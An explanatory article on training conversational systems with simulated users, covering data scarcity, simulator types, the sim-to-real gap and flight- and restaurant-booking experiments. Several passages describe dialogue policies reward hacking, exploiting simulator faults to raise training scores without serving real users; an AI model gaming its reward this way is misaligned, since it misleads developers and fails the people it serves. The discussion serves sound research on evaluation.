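# Training conversational systems on simulated dialogues: when it helps and when models learn the simulator's faults

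## How simulated conversations are made and used for training

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers of chatbots, booking lines and conversational recommenders (systems that suggest films, songs or other items through dialogue) use simulators to test and train their products. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, trace simulated users in information retrieval back to the 1970s, and in dialogue systems to a few decades later. Simulators produce synthetic dialogues, in which a program wrote at least the user's turns. People who use a system trained on these dialogues may not behave as the simulator did. The difference between the system's performance with simulated users and with real ones is called the sim-to-real gap.

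### Why real conversations are scarce

A new system has no users, and so no conversations to learn from. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007): the developer needs recorded dialogues to build the system and a working system to record dialogues. A hidden person can play the part of the machine while the developer records what callers say, but this takes time, and the callers may talk as they would to another human being. A recorded collection of the period held about 1,000 dialogues, but a dialogue manager that learned statistically needed about 10,000. *Learning Personalized User Preference from Cold Start in Multi-turn Conversations* (2023) describes a simulator built for the same reason, as there was no user data before the product launched.

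Paying people to talk is the obvious remedy, and an expensive one. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of one human-labelled training example at about 1.30 dollars and that of a synthetic one, for a general helpfulness task, at about one cent. A thousand dollars therefore buys 769 of the first or roughly 98,000 of the second. (The human figure is an estimate from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and the examples are short chats with two rival replies, so a long service call would presumably cost more.)

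Privacy prevents researchers from collecting some conversations even when they have the money to do so. According to *STREAM* (2026), which proposes mining dialogue material from streaming media instead, service conversations are mostly held in private channels under privacy and commercial restrictions. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) needed German consultations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Hardly any clinic could share these, so they generated 452, and the text for each cost less than a cent.

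Some companies have plenty of real conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of the privacy policies of six American AI developers, concludes that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. The shortage is therefore partly due to who holds the data, and it is worst for small firms, university groups and anyone building a system for a new use.

### Three kinds of simulated user

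Whatever is inside it, a simulator does one job at every turn. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, write it as a probability,

$$P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi),$$

where $u_t$ is the user's next utterance, $C_{t-1}$ the conversation so far, and $\Psi$ whatever the simulator holds about the person it plays, such as age, tastes or expertise. The kinds of simulator differ in where these probabilities come from.

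In an agenda-based simulator, rules produce the user's turns. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave their simulated user a goal, made up of constraints (what the user wants) and requests (what the user needs to find out), and a stack of things still to say. For example, a caller might want a train from Leeds to York on Friday and need to know the fare. From the top down, the stack holds: name the origin, name the destination, name the day, ask the fare, say goodbye. The caller opens with "A train from Leeds, please." If the system answers "Leeds to Hull?", a rule compares Hull with the goal and puts a correction on top of the stack, so the caller next says "No, York." The caller gives the day later, because that item is still on the stack. One setting controls how many items the caller takes off the stack at a time, and so how forthcoming the caller is. Many of these simulators exchange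 labels such as inform(day=Friday) with the system instead of sentences. In an older, data-driven alternative, a statistical model learns from recorded dialogues which act a user is likely to perform next. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) call this model-based simulation in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*.

A prompted simulator is a general-purpose language model that is instructed to play a user but not trained for the role. The prompt in the toolkit *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) is a fair example. It contains a task description, the information the user wants, the conversation so far and, optionally, a persona. One version adds a separate prompt before each turn, used only to have the model decide whether to continue or stop. Suppose the model is playing a parent choosing a film for the evening, and the recommender asks, "What are you in the mood for?" A typical reply might be, "I'm looking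 for a light-hearted comedy suitable for children aged six and nine, ideally under two hours. Thank you for your help!"

A language model prompted to play a user still writes like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, and few real users write that way. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users. The researchers instead fine-tuned a simulator, training a language model further on what real users wrote. They took about 384,000 recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT, had another model summarise in general terms what each person wanted, and then trained the simulator to produce the human's turns instead of the assistant's. A special marker after the last reply taught it when users end a conversation. Playing a parent looking for something to watch, such a simulator might write "something funny, kids are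 6 and 9", answer the first suggestion with "seen it", and leave after the second without saying thanks. On a measure of how much the wording of opening messages varies, the fine-tuned simulator scored 94.6%, real users 94.0% and a prompted GPT-4o 74.4%.

That is a close match to people who chat with ChatGPT, but the match may not hold for people who phone a railway company. Developers often lack the recordings they would need to check.

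### Copying transcripts and practising live

Bernard and Balog distinguish two ways to use a simulator in training. A developer can run it in advance to produce a fixed set of dialogues, or connect it to the system and let the two talk while the system learns.

The usual way to train on a fixed set of transcripts is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. For each reply $y$ and the conversation $x$ before it, training adjusts the model's policy $\pi$, the rule it uses to choose what to say, to reduce $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. This makes the recorded reply more probable in that context. Often a single language model writes both sides of the transcript. *APIDA-Chat* (2025) describes the common recipe as prompting a model to talk to itself and then fine-tuning another model on the results.

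Live practice relies on reinforcement learning. The system tries replies, receives a score, and shifts towards replies that score higher. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, for instance, gave 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtracted one for every turn. This training takes many conversations (their system's performance levelled off after about 25,000), and few researchers could recruit enough volunteers for that.

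In live practice the simulator is the learner's whole environment, in the sense in which a chessboard and an opponent are the environment of a chess program. The system chooses its own reply. What happens next, and so which situations it will ever face, depends on the probabilities inside the simulator. Bernard and Balog put this into the learning objective:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \pi_U\right].$$

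Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and $\pi_U$ is the user's policy, which is the simulator's during training and real people's after launch. The best $\pi$ may therefore change at launch even if the rest of the formula stays the same. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, treat the real and the simulated user as two rules for moving from one state of the conversation to the next, and prove a bound on how much the resulting scores can differ.

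Developers often combine the two uses. Gao and colleagues describe systems that first imitate transcripts to reach passable performance, then improve through reinforcement learning. Both *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) and *Deep Dyna-Q* (2018) present simulator training as a first stage, followed by further learning from a smaller number of conversations with people.

### How a simulator's faults reach the trained system

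A simulator artefact is a pattern found in simulated conversations but not in real ones. Excessive patience is the best-documented example, and it predates language models. *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) describes the usual simulated user as an ideal one who answers every request without complaint. Ni and colleagues find that prompted simulators are too cooperative, too polite and too similar to one another. Naous and colleagues add that they rarely end a conversation.

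**Imitation.** A system that learns from transcripts copies the assistant's turns, but faults in the user's turns still affect it because the assistant's replies depend on them. If simulated users put every detail into their first message, the replies will hardly ever contain a question, and the trained system learns to answer straight away. A real person who writes only "something funny" then gets ten titles when one question would have served better. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conversations a system trained on and those it encounters in use. Where a language model also wrote the assistant's turns, the system copies that model's stock phrases directly. And if the assistant in the transcripts never makes a mistake, the trained system gets no practice in recovering from one. Wang and colleagues make that point about reinforcement learning on fixed recordings, and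 it applies to plain imitation for the same reason.

Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's faults more harmful by training the system to exploit them. Suppose a booking system earns 20 points when the user accepts a train and loses one point per turn, and the conversation ends with the offer. The system can guess a train at once or ask two questions first. The simulator accepts a guess 90% of the time because it is biased towards agreeing, while a real traveller accepts 30% of the time. After two questions, both accept 95% of the time. With the simulator, guessing earns 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 points on average and asking earns 0.95 × 20 − 3 = 16, so the system learns to guess. With travellers, guessing earns only 5 points and asking still earns 16. The training curve would look excellent throughout. Raising the training score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

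The frequency of a fault matters much less when a system learns from reward than when it learns by imitation. Suppose the simulator accepts a wrong booking only when the system words the offer in one unusual way, which happens in one dialogue out of a hundred. A system that copies those dialogues should use that wording at about the same rate, but one that learns from reward, once it finds the wording, is rewarded for using it every time. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) raises the suspicion that a policy was exploiting its simulator in this way. Gao and colleagues report as common experience that a policy fitted too closely to one simulator may fail with another, or with people.

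**Missing coverage.** A system never practises handling what its simulator never does, which leaves gaps in its training but teaches it nothing false. Yet researchers adopted simulators largely to improve coverage. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) argued that no fixed collection of dialogues, however large, is sure to contain the best strategy, whereas a system in live practice can try moves that nobody recorded. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) offers limited support for this argument, reporting that the system met more distinct dialogue states in practice than its training corpus contained.

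Simulated dialogues can only reach states that the simulator can lead to. A rule-based simulator is limited to what its author thought of. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018) lists as an advantage that a simulator makes the developer's assumptions about users explicit, but acknowledges that crowdworkers talking freely could produce dialogues the developer did not anticipate. Without further adjustment, language models loosen this limit less than one might expect. Stolte and Fetzer observe that repeated requests for a realistic consultation yield small variations on one conversation. When they drew personas, styles and an order of topics at random for each dialogue, the variation in the text spread over about two and a half times as many independent directions. A model trained on these dialogues filled in 64.8% of the fields in a patient record correctly,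 compared with 57.5% with the naive method. The test dialogues were generated scripts acted out by people, so the gain with real patients is still unknown.

Generating more data does not seem to solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget when spending was equal, which is a strong argument for using it. But most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance levelled off or even fell. They suspect that further samples from the same small generator contain less and less that is new.

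### Which tests count for more

A good score with the simulator used in training is the weakest evidence of a benefit. It shows that the learning algorithm worked, but it cannot reveal whether the system exploited the simulator's faults, because doing so also raises the score. Even without such training, scores depend heavily on which simulator plays the user. When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o solve coding and mathematics tasks in conversation, its success rate was 74.6% with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with their fine-tuned one.

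A better test is the cross-simulator test, in which the system talks to a simulator it did not train with. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues used one for flight booking in 2005, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. A system that has learned one simulator's quirks will often fail this test. But if both simulators imitate users with endless patience, a system that wears people out will pass. A more lifelike simulator is also not always better for testing. Bernard and Balog found cases where one simulator resembled real users' behaviour more closely, but another more accurately predicted how well a system would perform with them.

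Recorded human dialogues contain what people really wrote, so they are better than a second simulator for catching unnatural language and missing situations. To test a system with a recording, the developer shows it the conversation up to some point and compares its reply with the recorded one. But if the system asks a different question from the one in the recording, nobody can know how the person would have answered. A very good second simulator is therefore arguably better for testing skills that unfold over many turns.

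Testing with live people gives the strongest evidence, though how strong depends on who they are. Gao and colleagues separate recruited subjects, who carry out an assigned task, from actual users, who have a task of their own. Recruited subjects are expensive, so studies tend to be small and miss modest differences between systems. Actual users are more numerous and care about the outcome, but a bad system then spoils someone's real booking. Testing with people instead of a simulator does change conclusions. *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* notes that policies trained with simulators reach their plateau sooner than policies trained with people, but that this advantage does not appear when people evaluate them.

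Scoring conversations is a separate task from simulating them. Many recent studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies or whole conversations. Ni and colleagues warn that such a judge's judgments vary with the wording of its instructions. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with two people on 50 pairs of replies to requests for help. The judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

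## Flight booking learned from three statistical models of callers

In 2005, researchers who trained a booking system with a simulated caller usually tested it with the same simulated caller. Schatzmann and colleagues objected that this amounts to testing on the training data, and they measured how misleading it can be. They built three user simulators from one set of recorded phone calls, trained a flight-booking policy with each, and then tested the policies on simulators they had not trained with.

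### The recordings and the simulators

The recordings came from COMMUNICATOR, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which people phoned automated travel agents to book flights, and sometimes a hotel or a car. They comprise 697 dialogues between 97 users and four of the eight systems in the 2001 collection, according to *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2005). Engineers at AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon and SRI had written the rules of those four systems by hand.

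These simulators also work with labels instead of words. "I want to go to London" becomes a speech act (providing information), a slot (destination city) and a value (London). The labels are based on the speech recogniser's output, including its mistakes. In one call that Henderson and colleagues reproduce, the traveller said "October thirty first" and the recogniser produced "october three first". A simulator trained on these labels imitates the recogniser's errors as well as the caller's behaviour.

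The simplest of the three, the Bigram model, holds one table of probabilities,

$$P(a_u \mid a_s),$$

where $a_s$ is something the system has just done and $a_u$ is a possible response from the user. To fill the table, one counts how often each response followed each system act in the recordings. The model takes no account of anything earlier in the call.

The Levin model keeps only the sensible pairs of system act and caller reply. When the system requests slot $A_x$, the caller provides it with probability $P(\text{provide } A_x \mid \text{request } A_x)$, which sets how cooperative the caller is, and volunteers $n$ further items with probability $P(n \mid \text{request } A_x)$, which sets how forthcoming the caller is. Other system acts have their own short lists of anticipated replies. The caller still has no memory of earlier turns, since each reply depends only on the system's latest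 act.

The Pietquin model adds a goal, and the caller's actions depend on it through probabilities of the form $P(\text{provide } A_x \mid \text{request } A_x, \text{goal})$. In *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realisitc Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation*, Pietquin gives the caller a table of wishes, a priority for each (the caller gives up low-priority wishes more easily) and a counter for how often each item has come up. In the paper's sample call, the caller hangs up because the system keeps returning to the arrival city. For contrast, Pietquin includes a call from a Bigram caller with no goal, who asks to go to Paris, gives Brussels as the departure city, changes it to Paris, and then confirms a trip from Paris to Paris.

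An invented example shows how such a caller could teach a bad policy. Suppose the recogniser mishears one city in ten, and people in the recordings therefore answered "no" to one check in ten. A simulator that copies only this rate says "no" at random, as often when the system has the right city as when it has the wrong one. Checking then uses a turn and never improves a booking, so a system that loses a point per turn learns to skip it. Real travellers say "no" when the city is wrong, so checking would have caught the mistakes. Without it, the system sends one in ten travellers to the wrong city, even though every frequency in the simulator was correct.

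For the 2005 experiment, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young adapted the three models to the COMMUNICATOR calls, as they explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. The calls mentioned too many cities and dates to estimate a probability for each, so every simulated caller, including the Bigram one, drew a random goal at the start and took its cities and dates from that. No caller would therefore have switched from Brussels to Paris. The callers still differed in their choice of speech acts and slots, and these differences were enough to cause problems.

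### The learning problem

Schatzmann and colleagues limited the task to a one-way flight with four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. On each turn the system can do one of four things with each slot: request it, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly, or leave it alone. That makes $4^4 = 256$ combinations. Removing the one that leaves every slot alone and adding "hang up" keeps the total at 256 actions.

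In an explicit confirmation, the system asks the caller to verify a value ("You're flying to New York, is that right?"). In an implicit one, it includes the value in another utterance, usually the next question ("What day do you want to fly to New York?"), and the caller only has to object if the value is wrong. Implicit confirmation saves a turn but makes mistakes harder to correct.

A few fixed rules prevented the system from confirming a slot it had not heard, asking again for one it had heard, or returning to one already confirmed. It still had to learn when to confirm, which of the two ways to use, and how many slots to handle at once.

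The system lost 1 point for each action and earned 20 for a completed booking, with all four slots filled and confirmed. Partial bookings earned nothing, because the researchers did not want to hint to the system how to proceed. The states recorded whether a slot was confirmed but not which city it contained, so a booking with the wrong city confirmed would presumably have earned the full 20 points.

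The learning method was Q-learning. The system keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every state $s$ and action $a$: its current estimate of the total reward to come if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After each turn it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) := (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the call's new state, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best action $a'$ in that state. The discount $\gamma$ on later rewards is 0.9. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one, and it shrinks as the system revisits the same entry. In a made-up example, suppose an entry is 10, the reward for the turn is $-1$, the best action in the next state has a value of 18, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The new estimate is $-1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 15.2$, so the entry moves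 halfway there, to 12.6.

The simulator enters this formula only through $s'$, by deciding whether a question leads to a filled slot or to silence.

At first the system chose actions at random to try them all, and later it mostly chose the action with the highest value. Each policy had 100,000 training cycles, and increasing this to a million made no difference.

### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar callers

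The researchers evaluated systems on a different scale, which also gives credit for partial bookings. A system earns 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and loses 1 point for every action it takes, so the maximum score is just under 200. The researchers scored the four hand-built systems on 643 of the recorded calls, excluding multi-leg trips and counting only the part of each call up to the first flight offer.

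The policy trained with the Bigram model, the crudest of the three caller models, had an average score of 129.9 over 100 calls with its own simulator. This was 20% higher than the 108.2 averaged by BBN's system, the best of the hand-built ones. The policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin models scored even higher with their own simulators. By the standards of the time, all three policies were successful.

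The comparison was uneven, though, because the hand-built systems were scored on calls with people and the learned policies on calls with simulated callers. The ranking among the learned policies is also weak evidence for Schatzmann and colleagues' interpretation that a better simulator yields a better policy, since a more cooperative simulated caller would raise the score too.

When the Pietquin simulator supplied the callers instead, the Bigram policy's average score fell to 62.9, well below those of the good hand-built systems. The standard error was 14.3, which over 100 calls implies a standard deviation of about 143. No call can score above 200, so a spread that wide around an average of 63 means some calls scored below about −80. A call needs at least 80 system actions to score that low, so some of the simulated callers were evidently stuck.

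In the other direction, no policy's score collapsed. When tested with the Bigram simulator, all three policies scored about the same, with no statistically significant differences. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) shows the same pattern on an extended set of data, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry with language models.

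Schatzmann and colleagues took this to mean that a policy trained with a good simulator carries over to others. That may be right, but the result may also arise because good and bad policies all get roughly the same score with the Bigram caller. If so, a good score with that caller is weak evidence that anything has carried over. The drop to 62.9 is more informative, since that test did separate the policies.

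### What the policies had learned to do

The Bigram policy failed because in many states it chose to confirm something implicitly and do nothing else, roughly as if an agent said "So, to New York" and waited.

In the recordings, the system often gave an implicit confirmation and asked a question in the same turn, and the caller answered the question. The Bigram table treats each act separately, so it counts the answer as a reply to the confirmation too. It cannot represent that an implicit confirmation on its own often gets no reply, so the Bigram caller replies to it. The Levin and Pietquin callers mostly stay silent, as people do, especially if the city is right. Silence leaves the call in the same state, and a policy of this kind always takes the same action in the same state, so the system repeats "So, to New York" and loses another point. This would explain the very long calls.

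The researchers thus traced a simulator artefact from the table of probabilities to a specific habit of the trained system.

All three policies opened the call by asking for all four slots at once, a shared habit that the swap did not reveal. Averaged over the states of the dialogue, the learned policies requested more than 90% of the slots they did not yet know, while the hand-built systems requested between 24% and 43%. The survey by Schatzmann and colleagues illustrates the result with a system that asks for both cities, the date, the time, the preferred airline and a window or aisle seat in a single question, and a simulated caller that answers every item in order.

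Asking several questions at once is the best strategy with these simulators. Each action loses 1 point whether it contains one question or four, and none of the models makes a caller less likely to answer a question because three others came with it. The models could hardly have learned this from the recordings, because the hand-built systems seldom asked for so much at once. A real caller asked four questions together would probably hang up, or answer some of them in a long sentence that the recogniser would garble. Schatzmann and colleagues concede that the good scores are at least partly due to this over-optimistic model of the caller, and in the survey they expect the policies to do much worse with people.

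### An attempt to use the recorded calls

Nobody ever phoned the learned systems. As a cheaper check, Schatzmann and colleagues went back to the 643 real calls and asked whether the ones in which the hand-built system happened to act like the learned policy had gone better than the rest. For a call $d$ with $n$ system actions they computed

$$\mathrm{Sim}(\pi_d, \pi^{*}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta(a_i),$$

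where $\pi_d$ is the policy followed in the call, $\pi^{*}$ is the learned one, and $\theta(a_i)$ measures how highly the learned policy rates the action actually taken. In the main version, $\theta$ is 1 if the action was the learned policy's favourite in that state, 1/2 if it was the second choice, 1/3 if the third, and so on. They then correlated this similarity with the call's score.

The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the Bigram policy. Two other definitions of similarity also gave positive correlations for all three, with the Pietquin policy on top each time. Schatzmann and colleagues call the Bigram figure statistically insignificant. (The threshold they apply, 0.195, suits about 100 independent observations. With 643 it would be nearer 0.08, although 97 people made those calls, so the calls are not really independent.)

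The order matches the cross-simulator results, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, and part of it may come from recognition errors rather than the policy. When the recogniser keeps failing, a hand-built system has to repeat its questions, which lowers the score and makes the call less similar to what a policy forbidden to ask twice would do. No recording contains anything like the opening with four questions, so the method has almost no data on the habit that most needed testing. Henderson and colleagues had a related problem with the same recordings. When reinforcement learning chose actions purely by estimated reward, it almost never chose what the recorded system had done, and the estimates of where its choices would lead were unreliable.

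Schatzmann and colleagues describe the method only as a cross-check that a policy is rational and not merely exploiting its simulator. They leave open whether it can predict how well the policy would work in actual use.

### In what sense two of the simulators were better

In the flight-booking experiment, a "better" user model mostly means a more elaborate one, but a companion evaluation by Schatzmann and colleagues gives the label some independent support. They gave each simulator the system's side of real calls it had not seen and compared its replies with the callers'. The real replies matched 18% of the acts the Bigram model produced, 38% of the Levin model's and 40% of the Pietquin model's, so the Bigram caller was clearly the least lifelike. The Levin model came closer than the Pietquin model to the rate at which real callers completed their bookings, possibly because real people change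 their plans and a Pietquin caller does not. Callers from both models reached their goals more often than real ones but took longer to do so. One explanation the researchers offer is that real people hang up when a call drags on.

A clearly more realistic simulator does not necessarily train a better system. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman had only 130 recorded dialogues. They trained a physics tutoring system to choose between firm and muted feedback so that students would become more certain of their answers. One simulated student gave right or wrong and certain or uncertain answers at the frequencies found in the recordings, while another chose among the four combinations with equal probability.

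Ai and colleagues then tested both policies on the realistic student, which should have favoured the policy trained on it. In one set-up, 390 of 500 dialogues reached the target level of certainty with the policy trained on the evenly random student, compared with 222 with the policy trained on the realistic student. On their other measure, the two policies mostly scored about the same.

Ai and colleagues suspect that sparse data was the cause. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states never occurred in the recordings, so a simulator faithful to the recordings rarely visited them, and the policy never properly learned what to do there. A third simulated student, which answered entirely at random, didn't help either. It got 90% of the questions wrong and mostly went through remedial branches that the test seldom reached. When there are few recordings, then, making a simulator more realistic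 can reduce the range of states it covers. This result, too, comes only from simulated students, as the researchers left the trial with human subjects for later.

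## Restaurant booking: rule-based and learned simulators tested by people

After flight booking, restaurant search became the usual task for this research, and this time people talked to the trained systems. Researchers mainly disagreed about whether a simulator should follow hand-written rules or learn its behaviour from recorded conversations, and two studies from 2018 and 2019 reached opposite conclusions.

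### One restaurant request, step by step

The rule-based side mostly used the agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. It starts each dialogue by drawing a random goal using the restaurant database. If the goal is to find cheap Eritrean food in the south of town and get the restaurant's phone number, the stack of things still to say holds, from top to bottom, inform(food=Eritrean), inform(area=south), inform(price=cheap), request(phone) and bye().

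The simulator produces each turn by popping $n$ acts off the top of the stack, where $n$ is random and usually small. With $n = 2$, the caller opens with "I'd like Eritrean food in the south of town."

Suppose the speech recogniser gets the food wrong and the system replies, "Iranian food in the south. What price range?" This reply contains three items, and each triggers exactly one push onto the stack:

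$$P(\text{pushes} \mid a_m, G) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{push}_i \mid a_m[i], G).$$

Here $a_m[i]$ is the $i$-th of the $M$ items in the system's reply and $G$ is the caller's goal. Each push depends only on one item and the goal, so there are few enough probabilities for a developer to set by hand. The wrong food triggers a correction, the question about price triggers inform(price=cheap), and the correct area triggers an empty act. A clean-up step then deletes the empty act and the duplicate inform(price=cheap). Because the correction is on top and $n = 1$, the caller says "No, Eritrean," and the price stays on the stack for the next turn.

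Now the system reports that the south has no cheap Eritrean restaurant. The goal can't be met, so the simulator revises it before updating the stack. Hand-set probabilities determine whether it changes a constraint to another value, sets it to "don't care", or leaves the goal alone. If Spanish replaces Eritrean, the simulator pushes inform(food=Spanish) and the caller asks, "What about Spanish?" Once the system names a restaurant that fits, the caller asks for the phone number and says goodbye. If the system had already given the number, the clean-up step would have deleted the request.

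In a trial with 40 people, a system trained with this simulator recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), although the speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. But every task had a solution, so the trial did not test what the system had learned from simulated callers whose first request could not be met.

### Learning the caller from recordings

In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) kept the stack but estimated its probabilities from 160 recorded dialogues. A recording doesn't show the caller's agenda, so their algorithm works through the sequences of stacks that could have produced what the caller said and weights each by its probability. They compared this simulator with a hand-written one that had taken several months to refine.

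Thirty-six people tried the systems and judged the task complete in 97.2% of dialogues with the one trained on the learned caller, and in 83.3% with the one trained on the hand-written caller. Neither simulator accurately predicted the systems' scores, which were calculated as 100 points for success minus one point per turn. The systems averaged about 80 with people when recognition was good, while the hand-written caller had predicted about 95 and the learned one less than 60. Training on the learned caller therefore produced the better system, even though that caller's predictions were less accurate.

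In 2018, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues replaced the rule-based simulator's stack of planned user actions with a neural network in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Their Neural User Simulator learned to write the caller's sentences from 1,609 dialogues (11,638 turns) between people and an automated restaurant guide.

The simulator still begins with a random goal. It includes a type of food with probability 0.66, an area with probability 0.62 and a price range with probability 0.58, the frequencies in the recordings. After each system turn, a hand-designed program records four things as a list of numbers: what the system just did, which requests it has not yet answered, which constraints it has got wrong, and which constraints the caller has. One part of the network condenses all the lists so far into a summary $\mathbf{p}$, and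 another part writes the sentence $w_0 \ldots w_L$ a word at a time:

$$P(w_0 \ldots w_L \mid \mathbf{p}) = P(w_0 \mid \mathbf{p}) \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_0 \ldots w_{t-1}, \mathbf{p}).$$

The network outputs placeholders for values such as "Spanish", and the simulator fills them in from the goal. The network samples each word instead of always choosing the most likely one, so the same situation can produce different replies.

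Callers sometimes changed their goals during a dialogue. A caller might ask for Eritrean food, hear that there is none, and settle for Spanish. Each recording had one label for the caller's final goal, which would make the first request for Eritrean food look like a mistake. The recordings also had labels for what the caller had revealed by each turn, but a simulator can't use those in live practice because they include what the caller is about to say. Kreyssig and colleagues therefore worked backwards through each dialogue, copying later constraints into earlier turns unless the earlier turn had a different value for the same slot. In live practice, the simulator changes its goal when the system reports that it cannot help.

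### A large gap in simulation and a small one with people

Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies with each simulator, varying only the random starting point. Each policy trained for 4,000 dialogues, earning 20 points for each successful dialogue and losing one point per turn. They then tested every policy with both simulators.

The policies trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with that simulator, but in only 45.5% with the neural one. Those trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 96.6% of dialogues with it and 94.0% with the agenda-based one. This resembles the 2005 flight-booking result, in which the policy trained with the crudest simulator failed with a better one, while the others also worked with simulators they weren't trained with.

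The test itself may have caused part of the collapse. The agenda-based simulator sent labels directly to the policy, whereas the neural one wrote sentences that text patterns converted into labels. Errors in this conversion would have hurt the performance of a policy trained without them. Chance also played a part, since the best of the five agenda-trained policies reached 71.5% with the neural simulator, far above their average.

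Policies trained with the neural simulator also showed some sign of learning its faults. After 1,000 practice dialogues, they averaged 95.4% with that simulator and 97.3% with the agenda-based one. After another 3,000 dialogues, their average rose to 96.6% with the neural simulator but fell to 94.0% with the agenda-based one.

For the human trial, Kreyssig and colleagues chose two policies trained on each simulator: the one that had done best when tested on the neural simulator and the one that had done best on the agenda-based simulator. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, held 250 dialogues with each policy and reported whether they had succeeded. The reported success rates were 91.8% and 93.4% for the policies trained on the neural simulator, and 90.0% and 88.5% for those trained on the agenda-based simulator.

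When each pair of policies is pooled, the success rates with people are 92.6% for the neural simulator and 89.3% for the rule-based one. If the two simulators were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen, so the result favours the neural simulator but is not conclusive. The two sets of policies were 51 points apart on average when tested with the neural simulator, but the policies chosen for the human test were only about three points apart with people. One policy that failed in more than a quarter of its dialogues with the neural simulator failed with only a tenth of the volunteers.

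Within each pair, people gave the higher rating to the policy that had done best with the simulator it had *not* trained on. Kreyssig and colleagues took this as further evidence of overfitting, but the differences are only about 1.5 points, well within chance. This trial also gave people only achievable goals, so it left out the changes of mind that the researchers had put so much effort into.

### Six simulators for one restaurant task

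Moving from the agenda-based to the neural simulator changed both how the simulated caller decides what to do and whether it produces labels or sentences. Shi, Qian and colleagues varied these separately in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019). They took 1,310 restaurant dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of typed conversations in which a hidden person played the system, and sorted the users' turns into seven acts, such as giving a type of restaurant, making a reservation or asking for anything else.

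Three of their simulators chose acts with an agenda and hand-written rules. One then filled in sentence templates, another retrieved a sentence that a real user had written in a similar context, and the third had a neural network write the sentence. Two more chose acts with a network trained on the recordings, then used templates or retrieval to produce the sentence. In the last one, a single network did everything.

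Shi and colleagues trained one system with each simulator. Ten volunteers read simulated dialogues and rated the simulators, and 100 Mechanical Turk workers tried each trained system. The workers answered whether the system had solved the problem, with "yes" scored as 1, "partially" as 0.5, and "no" as 0.

| Choice of act, wording | Readers' rating of the simulator | System's success with its own simulator | System's average success with all six | Problem solved, according to workers |
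|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

Workers preferred the system trained with rules and retrieved sentences. It also had the highest satisfaction score, 4.52 out of 5, but for problems solved it tied with the system trained with rules and generated sentences.

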